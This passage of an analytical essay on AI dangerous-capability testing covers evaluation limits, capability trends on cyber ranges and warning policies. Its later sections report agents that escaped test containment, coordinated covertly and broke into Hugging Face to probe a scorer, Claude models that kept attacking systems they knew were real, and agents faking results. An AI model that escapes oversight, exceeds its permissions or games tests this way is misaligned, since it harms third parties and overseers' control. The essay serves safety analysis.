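The best reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that testers don't need to know everything a model can do. If a model clearly lacks an easier ability that a harmful task requires, it can't do the task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes a version of this point to the researcher Righetti. A model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe with respect to that danger, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make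 a weapon.

A test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, illustrates the reply. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes how METR told an agent to steal a student volunteer's login details. The agent made a plan, and in one run it researched the student accurately and drafted an email to him. It then failed to finish setting up an email account and building a fake university website. Without an account it couldn't send the email, so it couldn't have carried out the planned scam alone.

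The agent's chance of completing the scam can't be higher than its chance of completing the hardest necessary step. If it can set up an account in only 1% of attempts, it can complete the scam in at most 1%. This conclusion doesn't require a complete list of the agent's abilities, but it does assume that the step is necessary and that the testers elicited the ability properly. The second assumption is easier to defend for simple steps, because testers can fine-tune the model on human examples of setting up an account, which makes it harder for the model to hide that ability. They can't do this for a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

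Even here, the failure does not rule out misuse, because a criminal could set up the email account by hand and leave the research and writing to the agent. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt also has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The reply therefore works best when the model fails almost completely at a step that nobody else can easily do for it.

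Testing an agent on each step of a scam sets an upper limit on how often it could complete the whole scam, but this limit rules out less as models improve. If a later agent completes every step 95% of the time, the limit is 95%, which excludes almost nothing. The UK AI Safety Institute saw a similar change in biology, where language models correctly answered about 5% of 101 microbiology questions in 2021 and 60% in 2023. A model that scores 5% is unlikely to be able to teach someone to make a biological weapon, but one that scores 60% falls into what Anthropic described as a "zone of ambiguity", in which companies have added safeguards as a precaution.

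Testers can respond by testing for harder prerequisites, but this takes longer. The UK institute estimated that automated tests take a few days, while its most thorough assessments, which involve experts and sometimes trials with human participants, can take several weeks. It doesn't yet know how far the quick tests can replace the thorough ones. Harder prerequisites also resemble the harmful act more closely, so testing for them may be dangerous.

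*Safety Cases* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about arguments based on a model's inability to cause harm. These arguments can be strong when the safety margin is large, as with GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They become weak for systems that could automate half of all cognitive tasks, because such systems would probably have some dangerous capabilities, such as profitably copying themselves across the internet. The developer would then need to show that its safeguards work or that the system won't use those capabilities to cause harm.

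## The case that smooth trends give enough warning

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to justify the claim that a model is safe. Many supporters of today's testing policies ask only that developers foresee a danger in time to prepare for it, which may be possible even if no test can prove a model harmless.

The strongest version of this view combines four observations. A language model's average error falls steadily as developers use more computation. Dangerous tasks consist of many steps, and testers can track how often a model completes each step. Weak versions of a danger tend to appear before severe ones. New abilities take time to have large effects outside the laboratory. Few writers defend all four points, and some who argue for one doubt another.

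### Alarms that go off early

Holden Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and explains them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Anthropic and OpenAI make such commitments, and he disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both companies through her.

Karnofsky calls a capability threshold a "tripwire". In his main example, a model reaches the tripwire if it can guide someone without relevant expertise through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, whose chance of success would be above 10%. The developer could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely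 to steal the weights.

Testers cannot run the experiment that would settle whether a model has reached this point, because participants would have to build the weapon. They can instead give people laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but use a harmless substitute. They can also have a human expert advise novices by chat, as a future model might, to find the steps where expert help matters most. The most common tests are much easier, such as questions about biology and chemistry. If a model answers these worse than a person working without AI, it is unlikely to be a good substitute for an expert adviser.

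These easy tests give early warning because a model should pass them well before it can do the dangerous task. Karnofsky would add a buffer by applying the stricter safeguards when tests suggest the tripwire is near, before a model has clearly reached it. A developer can also estimate how many years remain before the capability arrives and hire enough people to have the safeguards ready by then. If it never arrives, the commitment requires little beyond the tests, so people who disagree about timing can still agree on the plan.

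Karnofsky thinks that the coming years "could see fast and hard-to-predict changes" in what AI can do, and that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. But he argues that preparing for a specific danger is useful even if forecasts of when it will arrive are poor.

### Weaker versions of a danger

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a general reason to expect warning signs: it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself. He concluded that someone will build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one, and that the weaker system will already change the world a great deal. He expected world output to double over a four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubled within a single year. Four years of such growth would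 be hard to miss. Even so, he thought there was about a one in three chance of a fast transition, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

The same reasoning applies to a single dangerous ability. Before any model can take over a hospital's network alone, another model will probably be able to do it with an expert's help on a few difficult steps. Testers who look for this assisted ability should find it before any model can do without the help.

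Christiano later applied this expectation to company policies built on if-then commitments, which METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had recommended to developers as a first step. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano wrote that there would probably be stronger signs of dangerous capabilities before a catastrophe. He put the chance at "well over 90%" that Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. He also thought very good policies, implemented effectively, could reduce the risk perhaps tenfold.

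Comments under the post describe how to make the alarm sensitive. One commenter, who helped draft Anthropic's testing method, stressed that a model passes a task if it succeeds in as few as 10% of attempts. Testers also spend about $1,000 on computation per task and fine-tune the model on similar tasks. Another comment recommends testing whether a model can copy itself and keep running without human help, because this is probably easier than almost anything catastrophic. But the comment also warns that by the time a model can do this, there is already a meaningful chance of catastrophe unless developers have much more comprehensive tests.

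Christiano's tenfold figure depends on international regulation as well as good company policies, and he gives no calculation for it. A commenter objected that even perfect tests would lead to a pause of at most a few years, which might be too short to make very capable systems safe. Christiano replied that the figure reflects his estimate of the chance of getting clear evidence before a catastrophe, and that such evidence could justify a much longer pause. Besides relying on gradual progress, he suggests that governments might limit how fast the effective compute of frontier models grows, partly to reduce the risk of surprises.

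### Slow spread from ability to effect

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on what happens after someone builds a more capable model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between developing new AI methods, building products with them, and people using those products. Each stage takes time. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

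Progress slows further when mistakes can cause serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor call this recurring obstacle the "capability-reliability gap".

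*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. On this view, AI methods may improve suddenly, but the economic effects would be gradual. If this is right, people would usually have time to respond to an ability that testers missed.

This argument is much weaker for deliberate misuse. A hospital may take years to adopt a new system, but a criminal can start using a model that finds software flaws the day he gets it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the difference in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument about misuse rests on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products whatever the next model can do. In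 cybersecurity, programs that search for software flaws have far outperformed unaided humans for years. Anyone could download them, and defenders made them a core part of their work.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the same adjustment to happen smoothly with AI. They think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk, and that models with published weights are only months behind the best closed ones. Restricting a dangerous model would then give defenders a few months at most. So their position supports investing in defences now more than waiting for a test to detect a danger.

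The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's general argument, both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *AGI is not a milestone* that AI systems might one day improve their successors without limit, which could cause some sudden effects, and they want early warning systems for this. They also expect risks to come mainly from deployment, which is hard to reconcile with the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out while still under evaluation.

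### How gradual gains can look like a jump

Supporters of this view have to explain why some test scores jump if capabilities improve gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed many such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for partial success. Their paper was about measurement, but their argument can also be applied to safety. If testers score each step of a dangerous task, they may see that a model is getting close to completing it while its score for the whole task is still near zero.

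Suppose a cyberattack has 32 steps, the model must complete all of them, and it succeeds at each step with probability p. If the steps are independent, the model completes the attack with probability p^32:

| Success rate per step | Average number of failed steps | Success rate on the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.2 | 3% |
| 97% | 1.0 | 38% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 72% |

The step rate rises by only nine percentage points in total, while the success rate on the whole attack rises from 3% to 72%.

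Testers who run only the complete attack may get no warning. If they try it 20 times with the first model, they have about an even chance of seeing no successes. They might report that the model can't carry out the attack, and then see the next model succeed seven or eight times in 20. Testers who score each step would know that the first model completes 90% of the steps. They could also calculate in advance that a model that completes 97% of steps would complete the whole attack more than a third of the time.

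The calculation also shows why it helps to count a 10% success rate as a pass. The model reaches 10% on the whole attack when its step rate is about 93%, and 50% when its step rate is about 98%. A company that sets its warning threshold at 10% rather than 50% gains the time developers take to raise the step rate from 93% to 98%.

### Why the steps may mislead

Anderljung and colleagues answer the scoring objection in an appendix, pointing out that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter. People judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes, and a mathematical answer by whether it is right. By the same standard, when the success rate on the whole attack rises from 3% to 38%, the danger has increased more than tenfold, even if the success rate on each step rose smoothly.

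Supporters of tracking the steps can accept this, because they need the step rate only to forecast the harm, not to measure it. But they need to know which steps to score before the jump happens, and Anderljung and colleagues object that the right measure is often unknown in advance. Suppose a model is asked to multiply 12 by 15 and adds them instead. Its answer, 27, is far from the correct 180, but it made only one mistake. Another model might reach 179 through a series of mistakes. The second model scores better if answers are judged by their distance from 180, but the first scores better if the method is judged. The two measures could lead to different forecasts of when a model will get such problems right.

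A list of steps has a similar weakness, because a new model may find a different route. If a model completes each step 90% of the time, it gets into the hospital's network 3% of the time by the original 32-step route and 43% of the time by a new eight-step route. Testers who kept scoring the original 32 steps would see no change, because the model's success rate on each step is the same.

Real steps are also unlikely to be independent. An early mistake about the network may make a model fail at many steps in the same attempt. In the extreme case, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has all its failures in the same tenth of attempts, so it completes the whole attack 90% of the time. The formula would predict 3%, making the model look far safer than it is.

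Agents can often repair their mistakes, too. If a model notices each failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%. Its success rate on the whole attack then rises from 3% to 72%, although its chance of getting a step right on the first attempt hasn't changed. A developer could cause this jump after the test by giving the model a better tool for checking its work.

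Average step rates can also hide a single hard step. Suppose a model completes each of 31 steps 99% of the time and the remaining one only 2% of the time. Its average step rate is 96%, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 27% on the whole attack. The true rate is about 1.5%. If the next model completes the hard step 90% of the time, the true rate jumps to 66%. Testers can anticipate this jump only if they track the hardest step separately and progress on that step is gradual.

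Step scores are therefore most useful when testers also run the whole task and search for new ways to complete it. Testers can then check whether the formula predicts how often existing models complete the task. If it doesn't, they have no good reason to trust its forecast for the next model.

### Continuous, predictable and early enough

People who argue from smooth trends often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that capability improves continuously, passing through intermediate levels. The second is that people can predict when it will reach a given level. The third is that the warning leaves enough time to respond adequately.

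Continuous progress can still be hard to predict. A curve may look smooth in hindsight even though nobody knew beforehand how steeply it would rise. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the multiple-choice test MMLU, where DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla did better than forecasters had expected. GPT-4 then beat both models and was again well ahead of the forecasts. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones until further scaling reversed some of those results, so even the direction of a trend can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor believe in gradual effects, but that doesn't commit them to thinking the effects are easy to forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they suggest that the word "normal" may have led some readers to misunderstand their view of predictability.

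Even a perfectly predictable curve can be too steep to give enough warning. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the ones next to it, but nobody would want to ski down it. He was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Davidson expected significantly superhuman systems within another year.

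The 32-step attack shows that the amount of warning depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a company sets its alarm at a 10% success rate and needs its new filter ready before a model reaches 50%. To get from 10% to 50%, the failure rate per step has to fall from about 7% to about 2%. If it halves every four months, the company has almost seven months, which is just enough for a filter that takes half a year to build. If it halves every two months, the company has less than three and a half months, and the filter won't be ready in time even though progress is just as smooth and predictable.

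A capability jump that nobody predicted may do no harm if the company already has strong safeguards. Karnofsky notes that many different dangers require the same protections, such as keeping a model's weights secure, so these could help even against risks that nobody has thought of yet. A developer with poor forecasts therefore has reason to build such protections early and to demand less evidence before using them, even though this would sometimes mean restricting a harmless model.

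Early warning helps only if people act on it. In the comments on his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that he worried mainly about implementation, because dangers seem extremely difficult to manage even after they appear. He thought this accounted for almost all of the risk, and that failing to detect a danger in time accounted for much less. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if AI showed signs of deception or pretended to share its developers' goals. The post argues that models have since done, or nearly done, everything on its list, and that companies should therefore pause. Since its author chose the conditions after seeing the results, the post is weak evidence that developers in 2020 would have agreed to them. But it does show that an early warning can fail because people come to regard each sign as normal by the time it arrives.

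## The case that testing before release comes too late

Smooth trends help a developer only if the next test comes before the model can do serious harm. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a test just before release may come too late. Car makers can crash-test a new car shortly before they sell it because the main danger is to the people who will drive it, but a powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still on its developer's computers.

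### How an unreleased model can do harm

METR is concerned that thieves may steal a model's weights and use them without the developer's safeguards, and that employees may misuse a model the public doesn't know exists. It is also concerned that, during training or internal use, a model may pursue goals nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers.

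The risk of theft makes training hard to reverse. A company can take a released model offline or forbid its staff to use an internal one, which ends the risk from that use. But as long as the company keeps the weights, someone can steal them. Suppose the invented company from the first section finds that its new model takes over fifteen practice networks, and cancels the release. Its if-then commitment has worked, but it still has to protect the weights from the many criminals who would want them.

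These dangers would exist even if a model's abilities were predictable. Unpredictability makes them worse, because a company that expects its model to be a mediocre hacker won't build a training environment that can contain an expert one. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes rules for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks. She wants the project's technical teams to report risks much earlier in development than is usual for other technologies, partly because new abilities can surprise even the developers.

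METR recommends that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommends that they forecast what future models will be able to do, avoid building any that their safeguards can't handle, secure their existing models' weights before developing a more powerful model, and monitor internal use. METR wants companies to disclose dangerous capabilities of unreleased models too, so that the public can prepare. For instance, people who know that someone has an image generator without safeguards can be more suspicious of realistic pictures.

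OpenAI has since found problems during internal use that its tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks and used by a limited group inside the company. After seeing new kinds of failure, OpenAI paused access, built tests for those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This supports METR's claim that internal use is risky, but it also supports allowing some internal use, because that is how OpenAI found the failures before more people had the model.

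There is less evidence of misuse by insiders. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A large amount of use can therefore take place without the usual protections, though the report's figure isn't evidence that any contractor sought help with a weapon.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

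The best-documented case of harm before release is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

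The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the attack. A rule that required tests only before release would not have applied to it. The agents had also begun to get around their restrictions two months earlier, during training. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

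| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to a shared software server | Responders traced an alert to the test but advised that they didn't need to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff closed the known routes and resumed the tests |
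| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and OpenAI made the connection the next day |

Underestimated capability was part of the cause. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment, but the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about. The company had chosen its restrictions based on how it understood the threat at the time, and later concluded that some were too weak for the capabilities the models had shown. METR also found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone, so even an accurate score for one isolated agent would have understated what hundreds could do.

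By 7 July, however, much of this was known. OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet and take over a server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents' abilities in May and June fit the definition of a capability surprise, but the decision to resume testing in July was due more to poor communication inside the company.

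OpenAI had also left its usual protections out of the test. It estimates that its current monitor of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a later experiment, the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by as much as a hundredfold. Both results come from OpenAI itself, which had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the results may make prevention look easier than it would have been in July.

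The test also gave the agents a reason to cheat. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR concluded that most of the attack was an attempt to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

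Capability tests measure what a model can do, so they are not designed to catch a tendency such as the agents' willingness to attack another company to pass a test. A developer could have forecast the agents' hacking skill perfectly and still not have expected them to use it on Hugging Face.

METR's investigators independently checked only part of OpenAI's account. They spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, and did not examine the earlier incidents in training or confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

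### Tests with a path to the internet

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Anthropic began to review its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company examined. The earliest incidents dated from April.

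In the most serious intrusion, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped after identifying its target as real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the activity.

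Faulty containment and instructions mostly explain the intrusions. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the internet available. The models used basic techniques against weak security and did not have to escape from anything. Anthropic had been testing such skills since February 2025, so it learned little about capability from the intrusions.

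But the models' behaviour surprised Anthropic. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real system and continued. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". It has since added a test that gives the model a faulty task with no permitted solution.

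Anthropic took about three months to detect the earliest incident. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objects that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. Anthropic found them through its own review, but it started that review because of OpenAI's disclosure.

The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. In one of its tests, Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to a headline on the page of Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 19 attacks between them. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so the model did not have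 to break out, and the surprise was again mainly what it would do with that access.

METR has collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. The total is a poor guide to how often testing harms outsiders, because it includes faked results, which are much less dangerous than a break-in. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data.

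To draw out a model's full ability, testers may remove filters and give the model more time to reason. OpenAI did both, and its agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more time to reason. More thorough tests therefore need stronger containment. The earlier tests that METR recommends need it too, because a model can do as much damage in an early test as in a late one.

### The pauses in training

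OpenAI shut down the internal model and its close relatives within days of discovering the break-in. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while the company studied smaller runs.

Before resuming work, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the work it covers.

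Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies have therefore accepted in practice that a model can be too dangerous to keep training under existing safeguards, whether or not they later release it. But they acted only after models had broken into other organisations' systems. No forecast or low safety margin prompted Anthropic's pause, and OpenAI continued its tests despite early warnings.

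### Safety cases before training continues

Developers could instead be required to justify a training run before they start or continue it. One way to do this is with a safety case, a structured argument that some writers want in place of low test scores. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and suggests that AI companies and regulators could use them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies them to the decision to deploy a system. In a safety case for training, the developer would instead have to defend the claim that it can safely continue a particular run in a particular environment.

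Hastings-Woodhouse would make such a case a condition for moving to each new stage of development. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would decide whether to train new models or give existing ones more permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. Her proposal is for a single government project. Private companies would need another body to play the board's role, because otherwise each company would be judging an argument it has a commercial interest in accepting.

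A safety case for training also has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the invented company trains its agents on machines that share a server with an internet connection. It argues that this is safe because the server has no known flaws and its previous model never found a new one. That argument is only as reliable as the company's forecast of the next model's hacking skill. If the training machines have no connection to any outside network, the argument depends much less on the forecast. Someone still has to check that the machines are really disconnected, which Anthropic and its partner failed to do. Disconnecting them also rules out some useful training, because agents can't learn to do web research without web access.

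OpenAI's plan to learn from smaller runs before starting its largest one has a similar weakness. Good behaviour in a small run is evidence about a large one only if behaviour changes gradually with more training. OpenAI's own records give reason for caution about that assumption. In one run that contributed to the model behind the break-in, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, while the rate of its more serious forms rose sharply. A safety case that the company approved at the start of that run could have been out of date before the end, so the case would have to include monitoring during the run.

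### Why a release test still matters for misuse

METR still calls testing before release probably necessary, though not enough, and wants more effort to go into the neglected risks at earlier stages.

Release greatly increases the number of people who could misuse a model. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt a serious attack. The expected number of attackers is 0.001 among 1,000 employees, compared with 100 among 100 million users. Employees may face fewer safeguards, but each would have to be 100,000 times as dangerous as the average user for the two groups to pose the same total risk. A test just before release therefore still comes in time to prevent most harm of this kind.

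The number of users matters much less for accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only a difficult task, plenty of computation and a way out of their environment, not a malicious user. Released models may be less likely to cause such an accident, because they run with more safeguards. Anthropic believes the protections on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents.

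Theft is the main exception to the argument about numbers. Testing before release does little against a thief who takes the weights of an unreleased model, because he has probably already decided to use or sell them and can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer needs to have secured the weights by the time training produces a model worth stealing, so it has to decide how much security to buy before anyone can test the finished model.

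## Do dangerous-capability scores rise gradually from one model to the next?

A developer that must buy security before it can test the finished model relies on a forecast that the new model won't be much more capable than the last. Several organisations have now tested enough successive models to give some idea of how often such forecasts are correct.

Suppose four successive models from the invented company score 10%, 14%, 18% and 22% on a hacking test, and the company knows each score to within five points. A fifth model that scores 26% continues the gradual rise, and one that scores 30% might too. A score of 45% would be a trend break, meaning a departure from the earlier rate of progress that is too large for the uncertainty to explain. The company would need scores from later models to tell what kind of break it was. If the next two models score 49% and 53%, there was one jump, and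 then progress returned to the old pace. If they score 68% and 91%, progress has become faster, and forecasts based on the old pace will keep coming out too low.

### Cyber tasks of increasing length

Cybersecurity has the most detailed public record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 on tasks sorted by difficulty. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

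In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI also uses time horizons to put models on a common scale. It assigns each task the time an expert would need. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' 80% horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. In a year, the horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Leaving out any single model changes the faster estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But in April 2026 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than either trend predicted.

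AISI can't tell how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are, because its test is too easy for them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Suppose a model can do 80% of all the hacking tasks that take an expert eight to twelve hours. If AISI picks six of these tasks at random, the model has about a 26% chance of being able to do all six (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). A model that can do 99% of such tasks has about a 94% chance. Both models can therefore get a perfect score, even though the second has a much longer time horizon.

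AISI concluded that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. It needs scores from later models to tell, but any model at least as good as Mythos Preview will also complete the longest tasks, so the ceiling will hide further improvement. AISI already limits how much text a model can process per task, because success rates would otherwise be too high to calculate a horizon at all.

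### Half an attack and a whole one

AISI also has models attack simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

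The number of complete attacks rose from none to three, while the average number of steps rose by a little over a third. A gap like this is expected when an attack needs many steps in a row, as the earlier 32-step calculation showed.

The number of complete attacks is weak evidence by itself, because AISI made only ten attempts with each model. If both models were equally likely to complete the attack, all three successes in the 20 attempts would still come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten.

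The average is also misleading because most of Mythos Preview's advantage over Opus 4.6 came from three of its ten attempts. Those three got past whatever stopped the others and completed the full attack, accounting for 96 of the model's roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6. This suggests that the model improved mainly at a few hard steps, which a forecast based on average step rates could easily miss.

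GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish the attack. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of individual expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a little below its earlier AISI figure. GPT-5.4, released seven weeks before GPT-5.5, passed 52.4%. A developer that tested its models twice a year could easily have noticed such a rise only after it had happened.

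### A network without a planted route

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

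On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models had solved the cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on shorter, individual tasks. Irregular tests AI models for security risks, and its results look very different from AISI's:

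| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting software flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| AISI: complete attack on Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

Small gains on individual tasks can add up to a large gain on a whole attack, which may explain part of the difference. The individual tasks also left little room for improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol could already do most of the tasks in two of the three categories.

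Some evidence also points to a new ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. If attacking a network with no planted route requires original research, testers who measure only skill at exploiting known kinds of flaw may not notice a model getting closer to being able to do it.

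The simulation was easier than AISI had intended. A faulty router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, and no security staff were there to respond. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. These limits matter a great deal for judging whether a model could break into a well-run company, but less for comparing the models, as long as all three attacked the same network.

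Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, so the success rate can't distinguish them, but time and cost can. The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers can therefore keep tracking progress by these measures after a score reaches 100%.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the rate of progress since April 2026 "striking" and saying no evidence suggested it would slow. This makes it less likely that April's results were an isolated jump followed by a return to the old pace. But AISI's trend is based on a different test from Zero Energy, so we can't calculate a new doubling time from the Zero Energy results.

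### Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend

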